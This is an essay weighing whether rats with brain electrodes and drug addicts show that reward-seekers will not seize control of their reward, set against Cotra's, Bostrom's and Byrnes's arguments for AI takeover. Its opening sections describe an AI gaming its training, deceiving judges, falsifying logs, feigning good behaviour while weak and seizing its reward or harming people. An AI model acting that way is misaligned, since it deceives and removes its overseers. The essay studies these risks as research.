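# Do rats with brain electrodes and human addicts show that reward-seekers will not fight for control of their reward?

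## The case that a reward-seeking AI would seize control, and the objection from rats and addicts

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its behaviour. A human judge or a piece of software gives the score, a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make behaviour that preceded a high reward more likely. In animals, "reward" refers to the brain process that similarly strengthens the behaviour that preceded it.

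One argument for catastrophic risk from AI is that a system that came to want reward would, if it had enough power, push aside the people who give out the reward, because they could also withhold it. Critics reply that rats that press levers to send current into their own brains want reward about as badly as any creature can, as do people addicted to drugs, yet neither usually tries to overthrow whoever controls the supply. The strength of this reply depends on what rats and addicts actually do, and on how much of it applies to machines.

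### Reward and wireheading

Developers usually count reward over an episode, a stretch of activity such as one game of chess or one programming job. Training pushes the system towards actions that make the total reward from now until the end of the episode as large as possible:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … up to the last step

Here r₁ is the reward at the next step, r₂ the reward at the step after that, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The sum has no term for what the developer meant the reward to encourage, so an AI can earn reward without doing what the developer wanted. Anders Sandberg and Thomas Moynihan, in The Conversation, give the example of a kitchen robot rewarded for the amount of cleaning fluid it uses. Its owner finds it pouring the fluid down the sink.

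They call this wireheading, which is a common but loose use of the word. In the stricter sense, wireheading means getting reward by acting directly on the mechanism that produces it, as when the robot leaves the fluid alone and rewrites the counter. The name goes back to rat experiments in 1953, when the psychologist James Olds put electrodes into rats' brains and let them trigger the current themselves, a procedure that researchers later called self-stimulation. Larry Niven coined "wirehead" in a 1969 science fiction story. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy surveyed the same problem in machines in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2013). He concluded that nobody had solved it for self-improving systems above a certain level of ability, although many people expected such systems to leave their own reward alone.

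A reward-seeker is an animal, person or AI that chooses its actions because it expects them to bring reward. Training by reward does not automatically produce a reward-seeker. For example, a chess program trained this way can aim only at checkmate. A reward-seeker's supplier is whoever controls its access to reward, such as an experimenter, a dealer, a doctor, a state or an AI developer. A reward-seeker defends its reward when it uses concealment, persuasion, theft or force to stop others from interrupting, reducing or withdrawing it. The most extreme form of this is takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will.

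### How wanting reward could end in takeover

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) presents the worrying case through a story about an imaginary company, Magma. Magma trains a single model, Alex, on a huge range of computer work, from chess and software to business advice, with human judges supplying much of the reward. Cotra assumes that Magma races to build the most powerful model it can, that the training method keeps working until Alex can do scientific research on its own and many copies of it could together defeat humanity, and that Magma's safety work aims at acceptable everyday behaviour without specifically watching for takeover. She adopts the first and third assumptions as a starting point for discussion, without claiming that they are true. If all three hold, she thinks takeover is more likely than not.

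The argument begins with training, which selects for high reward. High reward is not quite the same as doing what people want, because judges make mistakes. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably get more reward by lying about it. A system that understands how people score it will do best by giving them what they like, and by going against their wishes whenever that raises its score and nobody will catch it. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". While Alex stays in the lab, the harm is modest because it amounts to the kind of flattery and white lies that students and employees already use on the people who assess them.

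Magma also cannot give Alex the maximum reward every time, because training works by rewarding some outputs more than others. If a sloppy proof and a sound one both earned full marks, Alex would not learn to write the sound one. People sometimes mark good work down by accident, too. So as long as people control the reward, Alex gets less than it could. A system with permanent control over its own reward could set it to the maximum and keep it there.

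At first, Alex doesn't revolt because it is too weak. After testing, Magma releases hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to do research, and some of that research makes the copies faster, smarter and more numerous. Cotra compares their supervisors' eventual position to that of someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of everything that has happened since. The supervisors can still see whether profits are rising, but they can no longer judge individual decisions. At some point, a revolt becomes likely enough to succeed that attempting one has a higher expected reward than not trying.

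Cotra makes this comparison in words, but it is short enough to write out. Let H be the reward the system expects if people stay in charge, M the reward it expects after seizing control, F the reward after a failed attempt, and p the chance of success. The attempt has the higher expected reward when

pM + (1 − p)F > H, which is the same as p > (H − F) / (M − F).

As a made-up example, if people give the system an average reward of 90, seizing control would bring 100, and a failed attempt would bring 0, then trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success, p, exceeds 90%. If people give it 99, p must exceed 99%. Until the system is nearly sure of winning, it has little to gain by trying and a lot to lose. So if Cotra's argument is right, we should expect a reward-seeker to behave well while it is weak, and the same would be true of a rat.

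Cotra also doesn't expect a failed early attempt to solve the problem. If Magma catches Alex trying something and punishes it with a large negative reward, training will favour systems that avoid misdeeds people could detect and punish. This wouldn't discourage a successful coup, because nobody could punish it afterwards. She guesses that the punishment would mostly teach Alex to wait for a better chance.

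"Maximize reward" is vague, and Cotra goes through three things it could mean:

- Alex might aim at the number that a Magma computer records for the episode. Then it could eventually seize the datacentre, edit the number, and hold the building against people who want to take it back and enter a very negative one.
- Alex might aim at certain people entering a high number. Then it could take those people hostage.
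- Alex might aim at people believing that it is doing a good job. Then it could take over every source of information they have about its work and show them invented records, or change their beliefs more directly with drugs or brain surgery.

What happens to the people who supply the reward depends on how the system interprets "reward". If only the recorded number counts, the system can do without people once the machine is secure. If a person has to enter the reward or form an opinion of the system's work, the system needs to keep some people alive, though they would hardly be free. Cotra thinks most interpretations lead the system to seize control once it is strong enough, though she allows that some would be harder to satisfy than others.

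In the *Appendices* to the essay, also published on the blog Cold Takes, Cotra suggests some less drastic moves. Alex could touch up the logs of its actions before the judges see them, alter the scoring website so that a thumbs-down is recorded as a thumbs-up, or bribe an employee with ideas that would win them a promotion. She is unsure how often a system would try such things in the lab, since the consequences of discovery would be severe. These moves look much more like what people ordinarily associate with addiction than a coup does, and they show that an AI has options other than obedience and takeover.

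Cotra does not think takeover requires a reward-seeker. In her view, an AI with quite different motives would also do better outside human control, because people would otherwise keep using reward to reshape it. Showing that reward-seekers are harmless would therefore not rule out takeover by an AI with other motives.

### The objection as an inference

The objection comes up in conversation but seems to have no standard written version. The clearest statement of it is probably in *AGI and Wireheading*, a thread on the forum of Numenta, a company that bases its AI work on theories of the neocortex. One participant argued that an animal or an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with abilities as broad as a person's) with access to its own brain would addict itself to a new, easier reward and remove whatever caused it pain, making it "no more dangerous than an out-of-control drug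 addict". Another pointed out that serious addicts do protect their supply from people who might intervene, but put just enough energy into hiding the habit and the rest into the habit itself. This participant added that addicts don't often imprison or kill their family and friends.

Put as an explicit inference, which is a reconstruction and not anyone's own wording, the objection goes like this:

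1. Rats with self-stimulation electrodes and people addicted to drugs want reward intensely.
2. They rarely try to dominate whoever controls their supply.
3. So wanting reward intensely does not by itself lead to attempts at domination.
4. An AI that wanted reward would resemble the rats and the addicts in whatever keeps them from fighting.
5. So an AI that wanted reward would probably not try to take over.

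The claim that rats and addicts rarely go after their suppliers needs checking. The same forum thread opens with the remark that people on hard drugs routinely do things they would once have found unconscionable in order to get more. Even if the claim is true, Cotra can accept that wanting reward does not by itself produce rebellion. Her claim is that it does so when combined with excellent odds of success, which no laboratory rat has. The objection depends almost entirely on the supposed resemblance between the AI and these rats and addicts.

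Cotra has a comparison of her own that bears on this, though she aimed it at experiments on today's AI models and not at brain stimulation. In the appendices on Cold Takes she imagines aliens, less advanced than humans, who learn that a human spaceship will land on their planet in ten years. They want to know whether the humans will conquer them. Experiments on mice would tell them very little, she thinks, and they might do better to reason from what they already believe. By the same logic a docile rat is weak evidence about a system that can read, plan and write software. (She calls the example deliberately extreme, and she sees more hope in experiments on small AI models than the aliens should see in mice.)

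Human addicts are stronger evidence for the objection than the rats are. Adults with addictions can plan and deceive, and some of them could easily overpower a dealer or a pharmacist. If wanting reward reliably drove agents to dominate their suppliers whenever they had the means, we would expect to see addicts do this fairly often. The mouse comparison does not answer this part of the objection.

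The objection is less comforting than it first sounds, though. The participant who described addicts hiding their habit imagined the AI killing the first person who reached for the off switch and threatening to kill anyone else who tried, with "maybe dozens or hundreds of deaths" before humanity backed off and left it alone to enjoy its reward. The participant objected only that killing or enslaving everybody would be overkill. But if an AI has used lethal force to put its off switch permanently out of reach, it has defended its reward and people have lost control of it.

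### The Lebowski theorem

The objection is often confused with a better-known claim that sounds similar. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach proposed that claim in a tweet, which Jason Kottke's blog reproduced as *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, after the contented layabout in the film *The Big Lebowski*. Bach wrote that no superintelligent AI is going to "bother with a task that is harder than ...". He was arguing against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the Earth and then much of space into paperclip factories. In Bach's view, the AI would have no reason to do this if it could alter itself to feel as though it had all the paperclips it could want.

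Bach's claim is a joke with a serious idea in it, not a mathematical theorem. It also addresses a different question from the objection. Bach's claim is that a superintelligence would get its reward by the shortest route, without needing the outside world. The objection from rats and addicts is about what a reward-seeker does to keep a supply that somebody else could cut off. Someone could accept either and reject the other. Cotra, for instance, agrees that a system might tamper with its reward directly, but she worries about what happens next, because the reward is stored on a computer controlled by people who want it to do some work.

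The usual reply to Bach is that once the AI has set its reward to the maximum, the main remaining risk is that someone will notice and set it back, or turn the machine off. A system that counts future reward has a reason to prevent that. A defender of the theorem could answer that the AI might also hack its expectations, making itself certain that the reward will never stop. But it has to judge that plan by its current expectations, and by those, the hack would not make a shutdown any less likely. The defender's answer works only for a system that does not look ahead at its own future in this way, or that damages its own judgement by accident.

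Another reply disputes the claim that a reward-seeking AI would not bother to seize control. A participant in *AGI and Wireheading* who took the danger seriously asked why an AI would be lazy unless someone had programmed it to be. A chess player who is almost certain to win still makes the best move, even if taking one more pawn raises her chances only from 99.999% to 99.9991%. Similarly, an AI in no immediate danger of a shutdown could turn to power cuts, then to clever humans, then to nuclear war, and look for ways to make each slightly less likely to interrupt its reward. The other side answered that wiping out humanity would take a lot of time, energy and power, and that a capable agent picks whichever of two routes to the same goal takes less effort. Both points are fair, but which one matters more depends on whether the system has anything better to do with its effort, and a system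 with a single goal may not.

If a system settles into bliss and stops doing useful work, its developer will switch it off and train another. So even if Bach is right about some systems, those systems will not stay in use.

Kottke noticed a forerunner in Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*. Lem's intelligent machines consider whether it is easier to do a task or to get out of it, and some play stupid so that people will leave them in peace. Even in this comic version, the machines have to worry about people, and they respond by deceiving them.

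### The addict as a warning

Some of the people most worried about AI use the same comparison. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI systems that would work somewhat like a brain, discusses a deliberately crude design in *Reward button alignment*. The developers connect the AI's reward to a physical button on a wall and press it a few times, so that the AI comes to want more presses. Byrnes calls the button "an addictive drug for the AGI". The developers can then offer a press in exchange for a working app or a better solar cell, and he expects the AI to try very hard to earn it.

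He also thinks the plan is terrible, because once the AI could seize the button, it would do so and wipe out humanity to prevent anyone from turning the button off. He finds it hard to say what the AI would do after that. It might force people to press the button over and over, drug them into wanting to press it, or build a robot to press it. Until the AI can seize the button or manipulate the people around it, however, Byrnes expects it to do a good deal of useful work, just as his addict cooperates as long as that is the only way to get the drug.

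Bostrom had made the connection earlier, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He rejected the idea that a wireheaded AI would lose interest in the world like a heroin addict, because even an addict acts to keep the drug coming. The AI would likewise act to secure its future reward, and enjoying the reward might take up very little of its time or intelligence. It could use the rest to make the supply larger, longer-lasting and safer, and there would always be some use for one more backup system. Bostrom had in mind an AI that already holds a decisive advantage over everyone else and tries to maximize its expected reward, and neither is true of human addicts.

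Bostrom is surely right that addicts work to secure their next dose. But that doesn't show that they would try to conquer their supplier. To conclude that an AI would seize control, Bostrom also assumes that it is powerful and that its desire for safety has no limit. The critics would say that his conclusion rests entirely on those two assumptions.

Another difference, Sandberg and Moynihan write in The Conversation, is that an AI that administered its own reward would be a kind of "super-junkie" whose bliss need not come with a stupor. Whether it would is an open question. A participant in *AGI and Wireheading* suggested that a flood of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain's reward system, may impair people's thinking because the same system is involved in ordinary thought. If an AI worked that way, someone could simply turn it off. If it could think normally at any level of reward,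 it could guard its off switch. A commenter under *Reward button alignment* argued that addiction tends to make people duller and weaker, while an AI that earns reward in training gets more capable.

### What would have to be true

Both sides accept that addicts want their drug, but they disagree about why addicts do not run the world. Four conditions must hold for wanting reward to lead to fighting for control of it. If rats or addicts fail one of them and an AI would meet it, their restraint is weak evidence about the AI. If addicts meet all four and still do not fight, the objection is strong.

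In the inequality above, M is large only if seizing the reward achieves the system's actual goal. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard writes in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that he avoids methamphetamine because his motives concern the world as he understands it, and becoming an addict would not serve them. Similarly, an AI that cared about correct proofs would gain nothing from a counter stuck at its maximum.

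The reward-seeker also needs foresight. It has to understand that somebody could later cut off its reward, and care enough about that future reward to start protecting it now. A fight takes effort before it brings any benefit, so a creature that looks only a few seconds ahead will not start one. Neither will an AI that counts reward only to the end of a short episode, unless it can win before the episode ends.

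The variable p, the chance of success, represents the system's power. With the earlier made-up figures, a system with a 50% chance should keep cooperating, however much it wants the reward.

The supply of reward also has to be insecure enough to be worth fighting over. If people always gave the maximum, H would equal M, and an attempt would not be worthwhile however likely it was to succeed. Cotra thinks H must stay below M because training cannot work if the AI always receives the maximum reward. Bostrom thinks so because some risk of interruption always remains.

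## Electrical brain stimulation in animals and patients, and what they do when it stops

The evidence on rats goes back to late 1953, when Olds, who was new to brain surgery, tried to place an electrode in a rat's midbrain at McGill University in Montreal and missed. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, writes that an X-ray showed the wire well forward of its target. But Olds had trained in the psychology of learning, and he recognised what the rat did next.

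Olds let a rat wander around a large box and pressed a button to send a brief current into its brain whenever it went to one corner. The rat returned to that corner several times, then went elsewhere and fell asleep. The next day it was even keener on the corner. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) quotes Olds's 1956 article in *Scientific American* on what followed. Olds could draw the rat to a different corner within five minutes by giving it a small shock for each step in the right direction, and after that he could draw it to almost any spot he chose. He then withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat in a T-shaped maze, with mash in both arms and the current available halfway along the right one. The rat learned to go to the halfway point and always stopped there without going on to the food.

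In these first tests, a man supplied the current by pressing a button and used it to lead the rat about. In Thompson's memoir, a former colleague recalls that Olds liked to act out the rat's reaction to the first pulse. It stopped, took two careful steps backwards and peered up at him. Olds joked that it wanted to repeat whatever it had just done. Apart from that look, nothing in these accounts suggests that the rat connected the current with the man.

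### The lever

Olds then let the rats deliver the current themselves. Peter Milner, a graduate student in the same laboratory, built a Skinner box, in which the animal presses a lever for a reward and the experimenter counts the presses. The first rat took two to five minutes to learn, then pressed about once every five seconds. Olds and Milner (1954) published the results from a larger group in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*. At that stage the septal area, near the midline towards the front of the brain, seemed the most rewarding place to put the wire. Bursten and Delgado (1958) reported in *Positive reinforcement induced by intracerebral stimulation in the monkey* that brain stimulation could also reward monkeys.

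Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, describes the later version of the apparatus. A plastic holder screwed to the skull carried two thin silver wires, insulated except at the tips. When the rat stepped on a pedal, a weak alternating current flowed for at most half a second, and the rat had to release the pedal and press again to get more. The pedal stood by the only opening in the box, so even when it did nothing, rats stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour and about five times an hour or less after that. If the current was rewarding, they pressed at least 200 times in the first hour. At some brain sites the current was unpleasant, and the rats pressed only two or three times in the whole test.

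The effect of the current depended strongly on where the wire was. In one early experiment, Olds placed 76 electrodes to try to sample the middle and front of the brain at random. Rats worked for the current at 36 sites and avoided it at 11, and it had no effect on motivation at the other 29. With the wire at the back of the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that helps control hunger, thirst and sex, rats often pressed about 5,000 times an hour. Near the front of the forebrain, rates fell as low as about 200. *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a later review from the University of Michigan, where Olds had moved, gives 10,000 presses an hour for the sides of the hypothalamus and about 500 for the older, smell-related parts of the cortex.

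A rat with an electrode in its brain may be anything from mildly interested to frantic, and the objection is about the frantic rats.

### How much they wanted it

Pressing a pedal is easy, and a fast rate might only mean that the current makes a rat's legs twitch or traps it in some sort of compulsion. Olds therefore also made rats run for the current. In a maze, they were by the end as fast as equally hungry rats running for food. In a straight runway, they were much faster than the rats running for food.

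Olds also used a box with a lever at each end and an electrified grid in between. The rat got three pulses of brain stimulation at one lever, then had to cross the grid, which shocked its feet, to get three more at the other. Olds increased the foot shock until the rat would no longer cross. Well-fed rats running for brain stimulation put up with far more pain than rats running for food after a day without it. Olds estimated that the drive for stimulation was, in some cases, at least twice as strong as a 24-hour hunger. This is probably the best evidence that rats want brain stimulation intensely, although even these rats gave up once the crossing hurt enough.

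Some rats also became sated. One with a septal electrode pressed the lever about 1,000 times a day, whether it had access for one hour or for all 24. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus showed no such limit. But a current can be stronger than a rat wants. When Stein and Ray (1959) gave rats one lever that raised the current and another that lowered it, the rats kept the current within fairly narrow bounds.

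At many sites the appetite for current also rose and fell with the body's needs. Many rats pressed faster when hungry, though only at certain strengths of current. Olds describes a castrated rat with an electrode in the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the forebrain, that pressed readily for 15 microamperes after testosterone injections but ignored even 55 microamperes when its hormone level fell. Olds took such results to mean that the current was exciting brain cells that normally respond to food or sex. If so, the rats at these sites had an appetite that came and went with their bodily state and that the electrode could satisfy, rather than a separate, permanent desire for reward.

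### Did the rats press until they died?

In the popular version of the 1954 experiment, the rats pressed the lever until they died. Teaching material from ENS Lyon, a French university, gives a milder version, in which the rat stimulates itself without stopping and no longer takes the time to eat.

The rats of 1954 did not press themselves to death. The longest sessions in Olds's 1958 article lasted 48 hours. In one, a rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Olds writes that rats with hypothalamic electrodes kept pressing for as long as they physically could, which for this rat meant until it fell asleep. The first rat, the one with the misplaced wire, died before Olds and Milner had finished testing it. Norgren gives no cause, but he describes its tests as taking place on a table top, with Olds rather than the rat working the switch.

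The idea that rats will starve for brain stimulation comes from different experiments, the best known of which Aryeh Routtenberg and J. Lindy published in 1965. Their rats could eat for only one hour a day, and during that hour they could press one lever for food or another for current. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus chose the current and starved. The short feeding time matters because these rats could not press for hours and eat afterwards, as they could have if food had always been available.

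Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, examined why rats neglect food and water for brain stimulation. They kept 16 rats without water for 23½ hours a day, then gave them half an hour with two levers, one for water and one for current. After a two-week break they repeated the test with food in place of water. Eight rats almost completely neglected the water, and the same eight neglected the food. The other eight kept drinking and eating. Seven of the self-deprivers had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that runs through the hypothalamus, and the eighth had one in a part of the midbrain where the fibres come together again. None of the other eight rats had an electrode in the bundle.

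Rossi and Stutz tested whether the current had made the rats feel full or upset them too much to eat. They had taped the exact timing of each rat's presses, and they now played the tape back so that the rat received the same pulses without pressing. Only the food or water lever worked. The rats ate and drank about as much as they normally did. So they had been hungry all along, and had passed up the food because they preferred the current, which was stronger and arrived at once.

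The outcome was less grim when a rat had more time. In *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, Valenstein and Beer (1964) left one rat with a working lever for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute over the whole period, about 840,000 in all, and showed no sign of stopping when the experimenters ended the test. The rat must have taken breaks to drink, since no rat can live for 20 days without water, and it almost certainly ate as well.

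Rats do not always choose brain stimulation over food. In a more recent experiment, rats choosing between sugar pellets and stimulation either preferred the sugar or had no clear preference, depending on the frequency of the pulses and the number of pellets. Some rats do ignore food for stimulation, but their electrodes are in particular places and they usually have very little time to choose.

Self-starvation is a problem for the objection. It is evidence that some rats want the current very much, but also that they do nothing to protect their future supply, because a rat that starves to death gets no more current. An animal that won't pause for a few minutes to eat, even to stay alive, is very unlikely to fight its supplier for next week's reward.

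### What happens when the current stops

After the first rat in the lever box had been pressing for half an hour, Olds switched off the current. The rat pressed the lever about seven more times and went to sleep. If he turned the current back on and gave the animal one free shock, it started pressing again. He could repeat this as often as he liked.

An animal that had been working for brain stimulation hundreds of times an hour went to sleep when the stimulation stopped entirely, which is a very docile response to losing a reward.

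Rats also gave up quickly after long training. Yamanaka (1969), in *脳内自己刺激における消去抵抗の決定要因* ("Determinants of resistance to extinction in brain self-stimulation"), let five groups of five rats give themselves 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 pulses before the current went off. Psychologists call it extinction when an animal gradually stops doing something that no longer brings reward. All five groups stopped about as quickly as rats in earlier experiments, although psychologists had expected 8,000 rewards to create a persistent habit.

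One free shock can restart the pressing, an effect called priming. Other rewards, such as salted peanuts, can have a similar effect, but it is unusually strong with brain stimulation. How we explain priming affects whether we should conclude that the sleeping rat still wanted anything.

In the early 1960s the psychologist J. A. Deutsch proposed that each pulse has two effects. It rewards the press that came before it, and it creates a drive to press again. Unlike hunger, which grows while an animal goes without food, this drive fades quickly unless another pulse renews it. On Deutsch's account, a rat stops pressing after the current goes off because it no longer wants the current, and a pulse it did not press for brings the wanting back.

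This account can be tested by cutting the current and removing the lever at the same moment, then returning the lever a little later. If rats stop because they discover that the lever no longer works, the delay should make little difference, since they can't discover this without pressing. If they stop because the drive has faded, rats that have waited should press much less. Deutsch and his colleague C. I. Howarth ran a test of this kind in 1962 and reported that the deciding factor was the time since the last pulse.

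If Deutsch was right, the sleeping rat is poor evidence for the objection, because it has stopped wanting the reward by the time it has any reason to fight for it. Better evidence would be an animal that badly wants its reward, knows it has lost it, and still doesn't fight. An AI's aims probably wouldn't fade in this way when rewards stop. They depend on numbers inside the model that are set by training and ordinarily stay the same while the model is in use, whether or not another reward arrives.

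But fading drive can't explain everything the animals do. In Olds's maze experiment, the rats began each day without having had any current since the day before. Their first run to the pedal took over 100 seconds on average on the first day, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three days. Olds pointed out that they had no "pretaste" to get them going. Some dogs press the lever before anyone has connected them to the stimulator. These animals remembered the current and sought it without a recent pulse to drive them.

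C. R. Gallistel, who had studied priming since the 1960s, came to a different view of it. Sax and Gallistel (1991) suggested that priming is a passing excitement that follows one or more very large rewards. They found that strong priming took substantially more stimulation than keeping a rat working as hard as it could. A rat can therefore work at full effort for current that barely primes it, which suggests that priming does not supply all of its motivation. Earlier researchers had also found drugs that blocked the rewarding effect of stimulation without blocking priming.

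The excitement is also fairly specific. In *Runway performance of rats for brain stimulation or food reward*, rats that received some free current before a run ran faster towards more current and slower towards food. Hunger made them run faster towards either. So a free pulse shifts a rat's interest from food towards the current, rather than just waking the rat up.

On Gallistel's account, the rat that fell asleep may well have still wanted the current, in the ordinary, cooler sense in which the maze rats wanted it the next morning. The lever had never failed before, but now it had failed seven times in a row, and the rat's excitement was wearing off. Giving up was sensible, because there was nothing else in the box to try. The rat could not reach Olds's switch and had no reason to think there was one. If it had wanted to resist being cut off, it probably could have done nothing except press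 the lever a few more times, as it did.

### Attacks on whoever is nearby

Animals don't always take the loss of reward so calmly. In *Extinction-induced aggression*, Azrin, Hutchinson and Hake (1966) trained pigeons to peck a key for food, then alternated periods with and without food. When the food stopped, the pigeons attacked another pigeon nearby, and some attacked a stuffed one. The attacks lasted longer when the birds had received more food rewards beforehand and when the last reward was more recent. Birds that had already eaten their fill attacked less. Rats also fight when their rewards stop, and their fighting tends to rise and fall with the accompanying burst of extra lever-pressing.

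Although the pigeons turned violent when they lost their reward, this isn't a counterexample to the objection, because they weren't trying to get control of the food. Neither the neighbouring bird nor the stuffed one had taken the food or could give it back. The pigeons attacked whether or not they had needed to peck for their food, and whether or not a signal marked the end of the food. Azrin and colleagues also considered whether the birds had learned to attack because food had accidentally rewarded it, and found that they hadn't. They concluded that the switch from food to no food was unpleasant in itself and produced aggression, much as pain does.

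These birds also attacked after the food had gone, too late to protect a supply. Their attacks faded as the foodless period went on, although a bird fighting to get the food back would have had as much reason to attack as before. A pigeon that guarded the feeder, or attacked the experimenter's hand as it reached for the switch, would match what Cotra has in mind much better.

A supplier standing next to the animal could still get hurt. But this kind of attack presumably evolved in birds and rats, and training a machine by reward wouldn't obviously produce it. So it adds little to the case for takeover, though it somewhat weakens the objection's claim that animals meekly accept the loss of reward. Olds's rats were alone in their boxes when the current went off, so we can't tell from their behaviour whether they would have bitten a companion.

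### Fighting over the lever

Rats do compete with each other for food. *Novel competition test for food rewards reveals stable dominance status* describes pairs of male rats that lived together and weren't especially hungry. When the researchers put a feeder of tasty pellets in the cage that only one rat could use at a time, one rat ate more than the other and also tended to be dominant in other tests.

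The obvious next experiment would be to put two rats with electrodes in a box with one lever, but there doesn't seem to be a well-known study of this kind. It would help explain why rats don't fight experimenters for their current. A rat can't beat an experimenter and probably doesn't know that the experimenter controls the current, but it can see another rat sitting on the lever and may be strong enough to shove it off. If rats that cross painful grids for brain stimulation would also fight a rival for it, their peaceful behaviour towards experimenters would mostly reflect the limits of what rats understand and can do. If they waited their turn instead, the objection would be a good deal stronger. The first result seems more likely, given how rats behave around a feeder, but this is a guess.

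### Patients who knew who held the switch

People with brain electrodes can understand where the current comes from and who can stop it, so they are a much better test of the objection than rats. However, there are very few of them.

Doctors began putting long-term electrodes into patients' brains for treatment in the 1950s. *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement* briefly summarizes the early reports and notes that patients' own descriptions were not extensive. Electrodes that the doctors believed were in the pathway that drives rats to press fastest produced "extreme euphoria". Others relieved pain or gave a feeling of well-being. Several patients with electrodes towards the front of the brain said they wanted to marry the investigator. This reaction was far from rebellious, but it suggests that these patients had noticed who controlled the stimulation.

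The most famous case is a young man known as B-19, who had depression and epilepsy. His psychiatrist, Robert Heath of Tulane University, described the case in papers from 1972, one of them written with Charles Moan. Heath's team gave B-19 a portable device with buttons that sent current to different places in his brain, and in sessions of about three hours he pressed for stimulation of the septal region more than a thousand times. He protested each time the staff took the device away and begged for a few more presses.

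Unlike any rat in these experiments, B-19 directed his objections at the people who were cutting off his stimulation. This counts as defending his reward by persuasion, but the papers don't describe him attacking anyone, hiding the device or scheming to get it back. He was also a psychiatric patient in a hospital, with wires in his head and staff around him, so he had very little chance of winning a fight and good reason to know it.

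Heath's work was unethical, and it is a bad basis for any general claim. B-19 was gay, and one aim of the treatment was to make him heterosexual. As part of this, Heath arranged for a prostitute to have sex with B-19 in the laboratory while the team recorded his brain activity. It is very doubtful that a troubled young man who depended on these doctors for his care could freely agree to any of this. The surviving account describes one patient, and it was written by researchers who had a strong interest in the result and reason to play up how powerful the pleasure was. No independent observer recorded what else B-19 said or did.

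*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a patient with far more freedom. Doctors had treated her severe chronic pain by implanting an electrode that she could control in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. She found that the current also produced erotic feelings. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family, and she developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She often tampered with the device to try to make the current stronger.

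Her tampering comes closer than any of the other cases to what people fear from AI. The device limited her reward, and she knew this and tried to get past the limit by tampering with the mechanism. This is wireheading in the strict sense, by a person who was already receiving a great deal of current. She threatened nobody, because she controlled the device herself and the limit was in the hardware.

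But at times she also begged other people to restrict her access to the stimulator, and each time, after a short break, she demanded it back. She cared about more than the current, and she could see what it was doing to her. Neither side of the argument about AI usually imagines a reward-seeker like this. The critics can fairly say that competing wishes helped keep her dependence from leading her to fight for control. But a system that wanted only reward would have no such wishes, and so no reason to ask anyone to restrict its access.

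A gentler example comes from deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons place electrodes in the brain and connect them to a battery-powered generator under the skin. A doctor usually sets the strength of the current. In *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (2012), Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins discuss a man who had this treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety. While a doctor was adjusting the device, the man found that higher settings made him feel extremely happy. He later asked for more current so that he could feel a little happier over the following weeks. The doctor refused, and the man accepted this and went home.

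His request shows he understood that the doctor controlled how happy he would be for the next few weeks. It is less clear how badly he wanted more stimulation. He already felt well, and wanting to be a bit happier is much weaker than the desperation of a rat that ignores food. He also needed his doctors to check the device and replace its battery, so attacking them would have been a poor way to keep the stimulation going.

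The published cases probably also make compulsive pressing and tampering look more common among people with electrodes than they are, because doctors write up patients who do something striking. But most people with deep brain stimulation have it for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, and the current usually relieves their symptoms without any rush of pleasure, so their getting along with their neurologists is almost no evidence about how reward-seekers behave. Very few people, and perhaps none, have received intensely pleasurable current, known who could take it away, and been able to stop that person.

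## How people dependent on drugs deal with those who control the supply

Patients with pleasurable brain electrodes are very rare, but millions of people are dependent on drugs. They usually know who supplies them, and a fair number could overpower that person. Some depend on a dealer, others on a doctor and a pharmacist, and all of them live under a state that decides which drugs anyone may legally sell. Hardly any researchers have set out to measure how often users try to dominate those who control their supply, so testing the critics' claim means drawing on studies of crime, medicine and politics that had other aims.

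### Paying the supplier, or working for one

Users usually pay for their drugs, and many raise the money through crime, though usually without violence. Goldstein (1985), in *The Drugs/Violence Nexus*, drew on interviews with 60 women about prostitution and drugs, fieldwork among 201 street opiate users in Harlem, and a study he had just begun on New York's Lower East Side. Most of the crimes he describes are shoplifting, prostitution and drug selling. He also cites earlier studies in which most heroin users avoided robbery if they had another way to raise money. Robbery is dangerous and carries a greater risk of prison, and many users are not inclined to violence. In the 1930s, Bingham Dai examined the criminal records of more than a thousand opiate addicts in Chicago and similarly concluded that their crimes involved "more the use of wit than that of force".

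Arrest records are a poor guide to crimes the police never solved, but the New York interviews support the same conclusion. In *The relationship between drugs and violence in the United States of America*, a later summary of about fifteen years of research, Goldstein adds con tricks and short spells of ordinary work to the list. He thinks these options explain why so few users turned to robbery. If so, the restraint that the critics point to depends partly on having an easier way to get the drug, and we should expect less restraint where users don't have one.

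Many users also go to work for the people who supply them, though the number depends on what counts as selling. Thomas Kerr and colleagues interviewed 412 people in Vancouver who injected drugs for *Characteristics of injection drug users who participate in drug dealing* (2008), and about one in six had dealt in the previous six months. Roughly half of those dealers said they did it to get drugs for themselves. Most sold directly, but some only acted as go-betweens or steered customers to somebody else. Asking about a person's whole history of drug use would identify more people, since users tend to get involved in the trade the longer they use drugs.

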